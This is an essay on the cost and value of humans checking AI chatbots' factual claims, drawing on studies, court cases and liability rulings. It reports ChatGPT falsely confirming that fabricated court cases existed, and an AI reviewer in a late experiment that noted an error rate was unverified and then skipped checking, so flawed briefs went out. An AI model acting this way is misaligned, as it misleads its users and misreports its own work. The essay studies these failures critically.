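- For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", though some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable.

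The models had improved in between, but NPR's stories were also older on average. Some had first appeared in December 2025, which left months for someone to debunk them.

### A billion answers a day

Reviewing every answer before anyone uses it avoids the delay, but the amount of work is enormous. As an illustration, suppose that chatbots give a billion answers a day with six claims each, and that checking a claim takes ten minutes. One person can then check 48 claims in an eight-hour day, and the world would need

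6,000,000,000 / 48 = 125 million checkers

or slightly more people than live in Japan. The first row of the table repeats this result, and the others change the assumptions. The faster time is roughly what clinicians needed in the VeriFact study, where they had the patient's record to hand. The share of flagged claims, 13.5%, comes from the earlier example of a checker with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

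| What people check | Time per claim | Checkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 10 minutes | 125 million |
| Every claim | 2.5 minutes | about 31 million |
| Only flagged claims | 10 minutes | about 17 million |
| Only flagged claims | 2.5 minutes | about 4 million |

In the last two rows, people would never review the one in five false claims that the checker fails to flag. All four rows also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, which is optimistic.

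If users checked the answers they receive, nobody would have to hire 125 million people to do it, but at ten minutes a claim, each answer would take an hour to check. Users could often find the information without a chatbot in that time.

### Where human checking pays off

Estimating how often a model is wrong takes far less work than correcting everything it writes. If a share p of claims are false, a random sample of n claims gives a margin of error of about

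1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 2,000 claims and an error rate of 5%, that is about one percentage point either way. Checking them would take one person 42 working days, whether the model gives a million answers a day or a billion. (The claims should come from different answers, because errors in the same answer tend to go together.)

Journalists have done this on a larger scale. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that staff at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed more than 3,000 answers about current affairs from four chatbots. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including sourcing problems in 31% and factual inaccuracies in 20%. With a sample that size, random variation would change the 20% figure by only about one and a half points, but a different choice of questions could change it much more.

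Such results go out of date with each new model, so Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* presents its daily test as a continuing project. Developers can use a sample of answers to find faults to fix, though this doesn't help people who have already received wrong answers. For example, Full Fact found that chatbots apply one nation's rules to the whole UK, a fault that training might correct across many questions.

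Full review makes more sense where an error could do serious harm and a qualified person is already responsible for the result. A doctor, for example, has to sign the note of an appointment no matter who drafts it. The clinician who saw Meg would know, without looking anything up, that she never answered the question about feeling suicidal. The clinician's check would therefore take less than ten minutes a claim and be better informed than a second run of GPT-4 on the transcript. This advantage shrinks when the reviewer wasn't at the appointment and has to search the patient's record, as the clinicians in the VeriFact study did.

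Human checking is most efficient for errors that recur across many users. Full Fact reports that Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search tool for fact-checks, contains over 130,000 of them, and that fact-checks were viewed more than 4 billion times in Google Search in 2019. That is an average of about 30,000 views per fact-check, though a few popular ones probably account for many of the views. Chatbots could spread the same work further. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have 2.5 billion users a month, so one corrected answer to a common question could reach a very large number of people.

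Human checking looks much more feasible for claims like these than it did in the earlier illustration. A thousand checkers can review only 48,000 claims a day, but if each of those claims appears in 10,000 answers a day, those reviews cover 480 million of the 6 billion claims, or 8%. Checkers would do even better to concentrate on false claims that a model repeats every time, because self-checks are worst at finding those.

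Fact-checkers need to know which claims recur, and this is difficult with chatbots. Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions* describes how its software monitors news, radio, television and social media for repeated false claims, while people research and write every fact-check. Conversations with chatbots are mostly private, so only the companies that run them can count the claims they contain. Outside fact-checkers have to guess what people ask, as Full Fact did with its 22 questions. A note like Meg's concerns one patient's appointment, so correcting someone else's note won't fix it.

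## Do people notice false statements when they review model output?

Human reviewers can correct only the errors they notice, and people can approve of a well-written answer even when it is wrong. Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

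The readers may have cared about accuracy even though they rated the two chatbots equally. The chatbots also differed in style, so readers may have marked the eloquent one down for the errors they noticed and up for its prose. Even then, a reward model trained on such ratings would learn that good prose makes up for errors.

There is more direct evidence that people miss errors, even when they choose the subject of the conversation. For *WikiChat* (2023), 40 people discussed a recent topic with either GPT-4 or a system that draws on Wikipedia. Ten of the GPT-4 users praised it, but their conversations contained many plausible false statements. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in 12 responses, nine of which contained at least one error. Twice, a user choosing between answers picked the one with the most mistakes. An expert on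 Italian comics, by contrast, challenged the model until it made something up, and noticed the fabrication. That user was looking for errors, which may have helped as much as the expertise.

People are more likely to believe a chatbot's false statements when it sounds friendly. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when its claims were blatantly wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect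 answers.

### How an available answer changes people's judgment

People can protect themselves from false beliefs by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how access to a chatbot affects this willingness. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

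The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, which had 843 participants. Half of them could consult the model. Some also won a small sum for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

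Without money at stake, access to the model raised the share of questions people answered wrongly from less than half to almost nine in ten. In another of the experiments, access also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. When money was at stake, people consulted the model a little less often and followed it less, but they still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without the model.

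The effect was just as strong when the answer appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results. In that version, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

The experiments show what happens when a model is wrong but don't measure how often models are wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5 and two other recent models. All three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. It is sensible to follow a tool that is usually right, and these participants had little reason to suspect that this one was nearly always wrong.

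### Checking facts with a model's help

A reviewer can also read a model's explanation of why a claim is true or false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with reading sources. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were false. Some workers saw only the claims, while others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation based on those paragraphs, or both.

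With only the claims, people were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanations, which took only 1.01 minutes per claim to use, compared with 2.53 for the paragraphs. But the averages hide what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
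| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so a wrong explanation was worse than no help. Having ChatGPT argue both sides prevented most of this harm, but people then did worse on the claims it would have judged correctly. Showing people both the paragraphs and the explanation did not help significantly more than showing either alone, though people took 2.7 minutes per claim and evidently read the paragraphs.

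Si and colleagues conclude that reading the sources is more reliable. On average accuracy, this depends on how good the model is. If it is right about a share *a* of claims, the rates in the table favor its explanations over the paragraphs when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

which is true when *a* is above about 70%. ChatGPT was right about 78% of these claims. With a model that was right about 95%, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with paragraphs, assuming they behaved in the same way. So a better model makes its explanations more useful on average, while about two-thirds of readers would still go along with each of its remaining errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those errors would cost.

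People who recognized that an explanation was wrong usually did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues. People's own memories weren't a good substitute. Nearly half of those who rejected a correct explanation had relied on personal knowledge or a guess, including one who thought they remembered a detail from a tour of Alcatraz.

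*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from a model's help in an experiment with news headlines. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The main measure for the first group was the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Fact-checks written by people raised this difference by 18 percentage points. Fact-checks by ChatGPT lowered it by 4.5 points, which could easily have been chance.

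ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, calling four false and expressing uncertainty about the other 13. Belief in the true headlines that it called false dropped by nearly 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, so some readers apparently took "unsure" as a reason to believe them.

The result is weaker evidence against AI fact-checking than it looks. The human fact-checkers had already reached a verdict in each case, while GPT-3.5's answers were often guesses about events it had no information on. A current chatbot with web search would probably give uncertain answers much less often. DeVerna and colleagues also told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but didn't identify the source of the human ones, so distrust of AI may have contributed to the difference.

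### Automation bias and how to reduce it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It is partly a reasonable response to the effort that checking takes. If a model is right 99 times out of 100, someone who checks every output will find no error in 99 of them, and most people will eventually stop checking. Rejecting correct output is also a mistake, so an effective remedy has to make people more skeptical of false claims without making them equally skeptical of true ones.

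**Showing evidence without a verdict** has the best support. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to review answers that a model had extracted from articles on endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One, for example, placed a Scottish study in Alberta. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people who saw the full article, and faster. People who saw a model's explanation were also fast, but missed more errors. The explanations may have been worse than usual, since the prompt told the model to justify each answer, whether right or wrong. The full article seemed safer for complicated answers.

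Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten kinds of assistance at Google DeepMind. They first had 475 people recruited online judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, using the web as they liked. The participants were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

However, the checker was much less accurate on sentences where repeated runs gave conflicting verdicts. On the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its verdicts conflicted most, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the human raters. Giving those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

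Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could see the search results and quotations that the checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. The overall figures imply that raters with this help were right on about 85% of the uncertain sentences, even though the checker was worse than they were at judging those sentences. When raters saw its verdicts and confidence scores instead, they relied on it too much.

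As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of assistance that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A company that tests its review tool only on new staff could therefore choose one that makes them less accurate once they have experience.

**Marking uncertain claims** has a mixed record. Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that earlier studies found it could help people recognize unreliable advice. In their own experiment, 208 crowdworkers accepted or rejected a model's verdicts on claims. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some neither. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarizes the work, participants found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful. They valued explanations most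 when the model was right or very certain, although reviewers most need help when it is wrong.

A general warning is even weaker because it doesn't tell the reader which claim to doubt. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, an icon warning that information might be incorrect did not reduce trust in the chatbot. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check whether evidence supported the answer.

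An optional fact-check helps only the people who use it. Nearly half of Liao and Sundar's participants used the check when it was optional. In the headline experiment, some people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. About half of them opened an average of 37 out of 40, and the rest averaged fewer than eight. Yazan and colleagues likewise found that some users always fact-checked a chatbot and others never did. Developers could require users to click on the fact-check, but users could still click without reading it.

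**Having the reviewer answer first** can also reduce overreliance, according to earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite. Someone who has already settled on an answer has to notice when the machine's answer is different. This is practical for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, but much less so for a two-page draft, because the reviewer would first have to do the writing that the draft was supposed to save.

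### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have the sources they need to check citations, but invented ones still reach the courts. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. One of the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited six court decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find them and told the judge, who fined two of the plaintiff's lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

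The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in standard legal databases. This self-check on an open-domain claim used no outside evidence and failed, as one would expect. The colleague who signed the brief didn't look the cases up either. A search in either of the databases ChatGPT named would have exposed the problem in minutes.

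Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025. This count doesn't give an error rate for lawyers, because it includes cases where people represented themselves and leaves out inventions that someone removed before filing or that nobody has noticed yet.

Sometimes a person checks the output and still misses the error. In 2025, lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright case brought by music publishers used Claude to format a citation to a real article. Claude gave the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The law firm checked the citations by hand and didn't catch the error. Someone who followed the link would have found a relevant article, and could easily have stopped without comparing the title and authors.

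The two failures need different remedies. A firm can prevent the first by requiring someone to open every case that a brief cites. To prevent the second, the reader has to compare each detail of the citation with the source. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the argument it is cited for takes even more work, because someone has to read the decision.

### Clinicians and notes drafted by AI

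A false statement in a medical note is usually harder to spot than a nonexistent court case, because no database lists what a patient said. The clinician has to compare the note with a transcript, a recording or memory. *New sources of inaccuracy* mentions that OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper has fabricated content in transcripts of medical conversations, so a note can match its transcript and still be false. A clinician who no longer remembers the conversation would need the recording to find the error.

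A clinician's signature on a faulty note doesn't show whether they read it carefully, skimmed it or didn't read it at all, so it's hard to tell from patients' records how often review fails. Someone skimming for anything odd would probably miss the false statement that Meg denied feeling suicidal, because it looks routine.

There is clearer evidence that medical readers can miss an error in text they have read. *ACEP Now*, the magazine for emergency physicians, missed the erroneous mention of injectable metformin in GPT-4's opening answer. It was a minor detail in a list of true statements, and the invented master's degree attracted all the attention.

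Careful reviewers can also disagree, as the clinicians in the VeriFact study did. Presumably some of them overlooked things, and others differed about how much support a statement needs.

### What careful review costs

The same study also provides some of the best evidence for human review. By the rough estimate given earlier, one clinician would match the group's consensus on about 94% of individual claims in the model-written summaries. Unlike people reading a conversation for general quality, these clinicians had a source to check against and a clear question about each claim, and they had to read far more slowly.

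People checked facts at nearly the same speed in very different experiments. The clinicians took almost two and a half minutes per label, and the crowdworkers who read Wikipedia paragraphs took 2.53 minutes per claim. The raters at Google DeepMind checked 25.2 sentences an hour, or about 2.4 minutes each. At that speed, an answer with ten claims takes 24 minutes to check and perhaps one minute to read.

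Adding more reviewers increases accuracy but takes much more human time. For the DeepMind raters working without assistance, a majority vote raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. This required an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, or about 13 minutes of human work. Showing a single rater better evidence would probably achieve a similar improvement with less work.

Reviewers can reject the worst answers quickly, since one clear contradiction is enough. Fransen's *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* describes a system developed with the University of Groningen to speed up expert checks of a chatbot's answers. Like the experts, it compares the answers with a company's internal documents. Incorrect answers are often easier to identify than correct ones, so the system can filter out clear mistakes before a person reads them. The remaining answers take longer to check because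 one that appears correct may still leave out something important, and an expert can only notice the omission by knowing what should be there.

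## When is it reasonable to rely on a model's factual answers?

At two and a half minutes a claim, nobody will check everything a chatbot writes, so people have to choose what to check. A check is worth its cost when

p × r × L > C

Checking an answer is worthwhile when p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the answer contains an error, r is the chance that the check catches it (the checker's recall), L is the loss the error would cause, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose p is 5%, r is 80% and the check takes $20 worth of someone's time. If an error would cost $2,000, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000 = $80 on average, so it is worthwhile. If an error would cost $50, the check saves $2 on average, so it isn't. The check breaks even when an error would cost $500.

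The rule is a simplification. L should leave out the work of fixing the answer once someone finds the error, and a check that often flags true claims creates extra work beyond the time it takes to run. The rule also shows why an easy check can be a poor one. Running the same model again takes almost no effort, but if the model repeats the error every time, r is close to zero and the answer is as doubtful after the check as before.

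### The number users rarely have

Most people can roughly estimate L and C, but they rarely know p, the error rate for their kind of question, and published rates vary too much to substitute for it. OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims on ordinary ChatGPT prompts were wrong, while about 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers to the hard questions in AA-Omniscience are wrong. At the lower rate, the $20 check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $3,125. At the higher rate, the threshold is about $190. For someone with $1,000 at stake, the check is therefore worthwhile at the higher rate but not at the lower one.

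Users can estimate p themselves by checking answers and keeping count, but this takes longer than most people would guess. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a standard formula for it. If k answers of one kind have all passed a reliable check, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Twenty answers without an error only show that the error rate is probably below 14%. Showing that it is probably below 5% takes 59 such answers, and below 0.85% takes 352. A company that gives a model the same task every day can collect that many, but someone with a single question about a pension has to judge by the type of question.

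### Five types of question

The table applies the rule to five types, measuring losses in minutes of work and assuming that a check catches 90% of errors. The error rate for obscure facts is Fable 5.2's on AA-Omniscience. The rate for recent events comes from the Washington Post's voter guides and is how often chatbots were wrong when they named a congressional district. The other error rates and all the checking times are assumptions.

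| Type of question | Chance of error | Time to check | Worth checking if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a supplied document contains | 2% | 2.5 minutes | about 140 minutes |
| A well-known fact | 0.5% | 1 minute | about 220 minutes |
| An obscure fact | 13% | 10 minutes | about 85 minutes |
| A recent event or current rule | 22% | 3 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Whether a cited source exists | 5% | 1 minute | about 22 minutes |

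Answers based on a supplied document are the easiest to check well because the reader already has the evidence. It is often reasonable to skip the check for a summary of a routine report, but not for Meg's medical note, where a false record that she denied feeling suicidal could do far more harm than 140 minutes of lost work. A reader who needs a summary to be complete still has to read the original.

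A model's answer about a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, rarely needs checking. The main exceptions are answers about subjects of popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time someone asks.

A model's answer about an obscure fact is more likely to be wrong and takes longer to check. Sometimes neither the user nor the model can find a source to check it against. The user then has to decide whether to act on an answer that has perhaps a one in eight chance of being false.

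Recent events and current rules are nearly always worth looking up. For example, checking a voter registration deadline on the election office's website takes about as long as asking the chatbot.

Looking up a citation is so easy that there is little excuse for not doing it. Finding the source confirms that it exists, but it still may not support the claim.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

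A common objection is that checking takes as long as doing the work without a model. Surveys of office workers give it some support:

- Workday, a business software company, surveyed 3,200 employees. According to Quartz, 85% of them said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, but about 37% of that time went on correcting, clarifying or rewriting its output.
- Foxit, which sells document software, surveyed 1,000 desk workers and 400 executives. Slashdot reports that the executives estimated they saved 4.6 hours a week and spent 4 hours 20 minutes verifying the results, a net gain of 16 minutes. The desk workers saved 3.6 hours and spent 3 hours 50 minutes.

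Subtracting checking time from time saved gives the desk workers a net loss of 14 minutes a week. But Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* gives a loss of 10 minutes for the Americans and a gain of two for the British, which can't average to a loss of 14. Rounding probably explains the difference, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Some respondents may also have deducted their checking time before estimating what they saved, in which case the surveys count it twice. Executives would also have spent time reviewing a draft written by a colleague.

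People who check AI output more don't necessarily gain less from using it. Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, reports that small and medium-sized businesses spent 26% of their AI time on rework, and that those with the most rework were more likely to report higher productivity gains. Perhaps these businesses use AI for more valuable work.

Experiments are better evidence because researchers time the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in early 2025, some with AI and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Lijo re-analyzed the data and found total hours rose by 24%. In METR's late-2025 follow-up, the returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned about how the sample was selected. The tools have improved greatly since, and programmers can test code by running it, so neither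 study is a good guide to checking facts today.

Another estimate comes from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the model's own time. An expert needs 404 minutes for an average task, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes and a person takes 109 minutes to review the result. Even if every draft were perfect, the work would go only

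404 / (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.6

times faster. If the expert has to redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's draft didn't beat the expert's own, the gain shrinks to 1.12 times. The true figure probably lies in between, since many weaker drafts need only small corrections. So review consumes most of the apparent saving but not all of it.

Time saved by using a model can also be lost later in correcting wrong answers. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The group with GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes each but produced 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer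 took less than about 47 minutes.

Handling poor AI output often falls to someone other than the person who generated it. Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review* describes a poll of 1,150 American employees, 40% of whom had received low-quality AI-generated work in the previous month. Those recipients estimated that each instance took them nearly two hours to deal with.

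The objection applies most strongly to checking every claim, which the decision rule doesn't require. If only two of an answer's ten claims affect a decision, checking those two takes five minutes instead of 25. In long tasks it also helps to check early, before the model builds on a mistake. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervising tasks of 8 to 16 steps finished 13.5% sooner if they checked at intermediate points than if they checked once at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early, but when it came late the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved.

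A reader can run an automatic check first. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that checking each article with a fact-checking program that searches the web cost 17 to 18 cents, while generating it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.4 cost 1.2 to 1.4 cents. The check cost about 13 times as much as the writing, which matters to a company that produces millions of articles, but 18 cents is trivial for a single reader. If 5% of articles contained a serious error and the program caught half of those errors, it would be worth running whenever such an error would cost more than about $7, not counting the time needed to review the program's flags.

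### Who has the duty to check?

The developers' contracts make users responsible for checking output. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, "including using human review as appropriate", and should not treat it as their only source of factual information. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make business customers solely responsible for that evaluation. Under Anthropic's stricter *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users should not rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Both companies limit what a consumer can recover to the greater of $100 and recent payments for the service, as far as the law allows.

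Anthropic's condition, taken literally, would require users to check even simple facts, such as the capital of France. It makes more sense as a way to allocate risk than as advice on when to check. Such terms also have limited legal reach. OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and someone a chatbot makes a false statement about may never have agreed to any terms.

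Professional duties can limit reliance on a model. A lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* therefore couldn't shift the blame to ChatGPT.

In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. It concluded that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* By that standard, a doctor or lawyer should check a model's answers as carefully as a competent member of the profession would, and how much checking that requires may change as models improve. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes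 that the statement isn't legally binding.

English courts may also ask for disclosure. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that the Council's interim proposals had exempted other documents if they named a lawyer who took professional responsibility for them. The distinction is sensible because a lawyer can check a legal argument against published cases, but if a model adds a detail to a witness's account, there may be nothing to check it against.

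Companies that publish a model's answers can also be responsible for them. The Taskforce concluded that a business can't escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, although developers of general-purpose models usually won't be liable for harms they could not foresee. According to *UKJT consultation*, the law firm CMS's commentary on the earlier draft, a customer's claim for negligent misrepresentation will probably depend partly on whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer. A prominent warning could therefore weaken the claim.

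In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). When someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publisher.

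Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI output blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is normally responsible for it, even if readers could disprove it by further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which has to be accurate even for people who read no further. The court added that the overview would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

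That is the same objection about lost time, applied to the developer. But the ruling is an interim injunction, and Security Management reported that Google said it would appeal. The ruling also concerns damage to a company's reputation, so it doesn't decide whether a user who relied on a wrong answer could claim compensation.

US law is less settled. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court has not found Google liable.

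Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires organizations that process personal data to keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, whether or not the error damages anyone's reputation. The Munich court didn't apply the GDPR because the publisher and its subsidiary are companies, and the regulation protects only people. A person has a better basis for a complaint if a chatbot keeps getting their birthday wrong. The error would be hard to correct in the model itself because edits to single facts in the weights are unreliable. The developer could instead block the answer or give the model a document with the right date, and the dispute would then be over which steps are reasonable.

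### Do rarer errors call for less checking?

People hold two opposing views on how much to check as models improve. One is that checking should decrease along with the error rate. In the decision rule, halving p halves the benefit of a check, but the check takes just as much effort. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 claims are false and reviewers catch 80% of the false ones, so 10 get through. If a better model makes only 8 errors in 1,000 claims, fewer will get through without any checking, and the reviewers will save about 42 hours.

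The other view is that rarer errors are more dangerous because people stop looking for them. If 5% of 1,000 claims are false and checkers catch 40 of those 50, 10 get through. If the error rate falls to 3% and everyone stops checking, 30 get through. People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, so even those who keep checking may catch a smaller share of the errors.

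Both calculations are right, but they give different results because the error rate falls further in one than in the other. Before the improvement, 1% of claims were false and got past the reviewers. More can get through afterwards only if the model's own error rate is still above 1%, since below that, fewer would get through even if the reviewers checked nothing.

In an example from Lijo's mathematical model of checking, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. Someone who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time then lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the language model makes errors in 2% of them or 20%. A better language model reduces the time this person spends checking, but the final work becomes more accurate only when the language model's error rate falls below 0.85%, at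 which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

This result depends on knowing the error rate. Lijo tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When its instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When they put the rate at 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time estimates in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. Adding a warning to treat the claimed rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of the 40 briefs with this warning, the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

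The reviewer was an AI model doing arithmetic it had been given, so people might behave differently. Still, the experiment supports the second view that a mistaken belief about accuracy can do more harm than the errors would if people expected them. In Lijo's mathematical example, a user who overestimates a model's accuracy tenfold loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, while one who underestimates it tenfold loses 7, so it is better to check too much when in doubt.

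Counting errors also leaves out what people do with the answers. Someone who used GPT-4 for quiz questions may use a better model for drug doses, so the average harm from an error can rise while the error rate falls. A hospital might also drop a pharmacist's second check because the model has been right for months. If a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the model repeats every time, the same wrong dose could reach many patients.

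People can reasonably stop checking every answer once a model's error rate is shown to be low enough. In another of Lijo's tests, a smaller Claude model wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% at 95% confidence. Checking every brief was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so it was reasonable to stop. But the count applies to one model and one kind of task, and a new release can be worse at some things, as GPT-6.2 Astra was when its search tool was broken. Anyone who stops checking everything should still review a random sample, and start a new count when the model changes.
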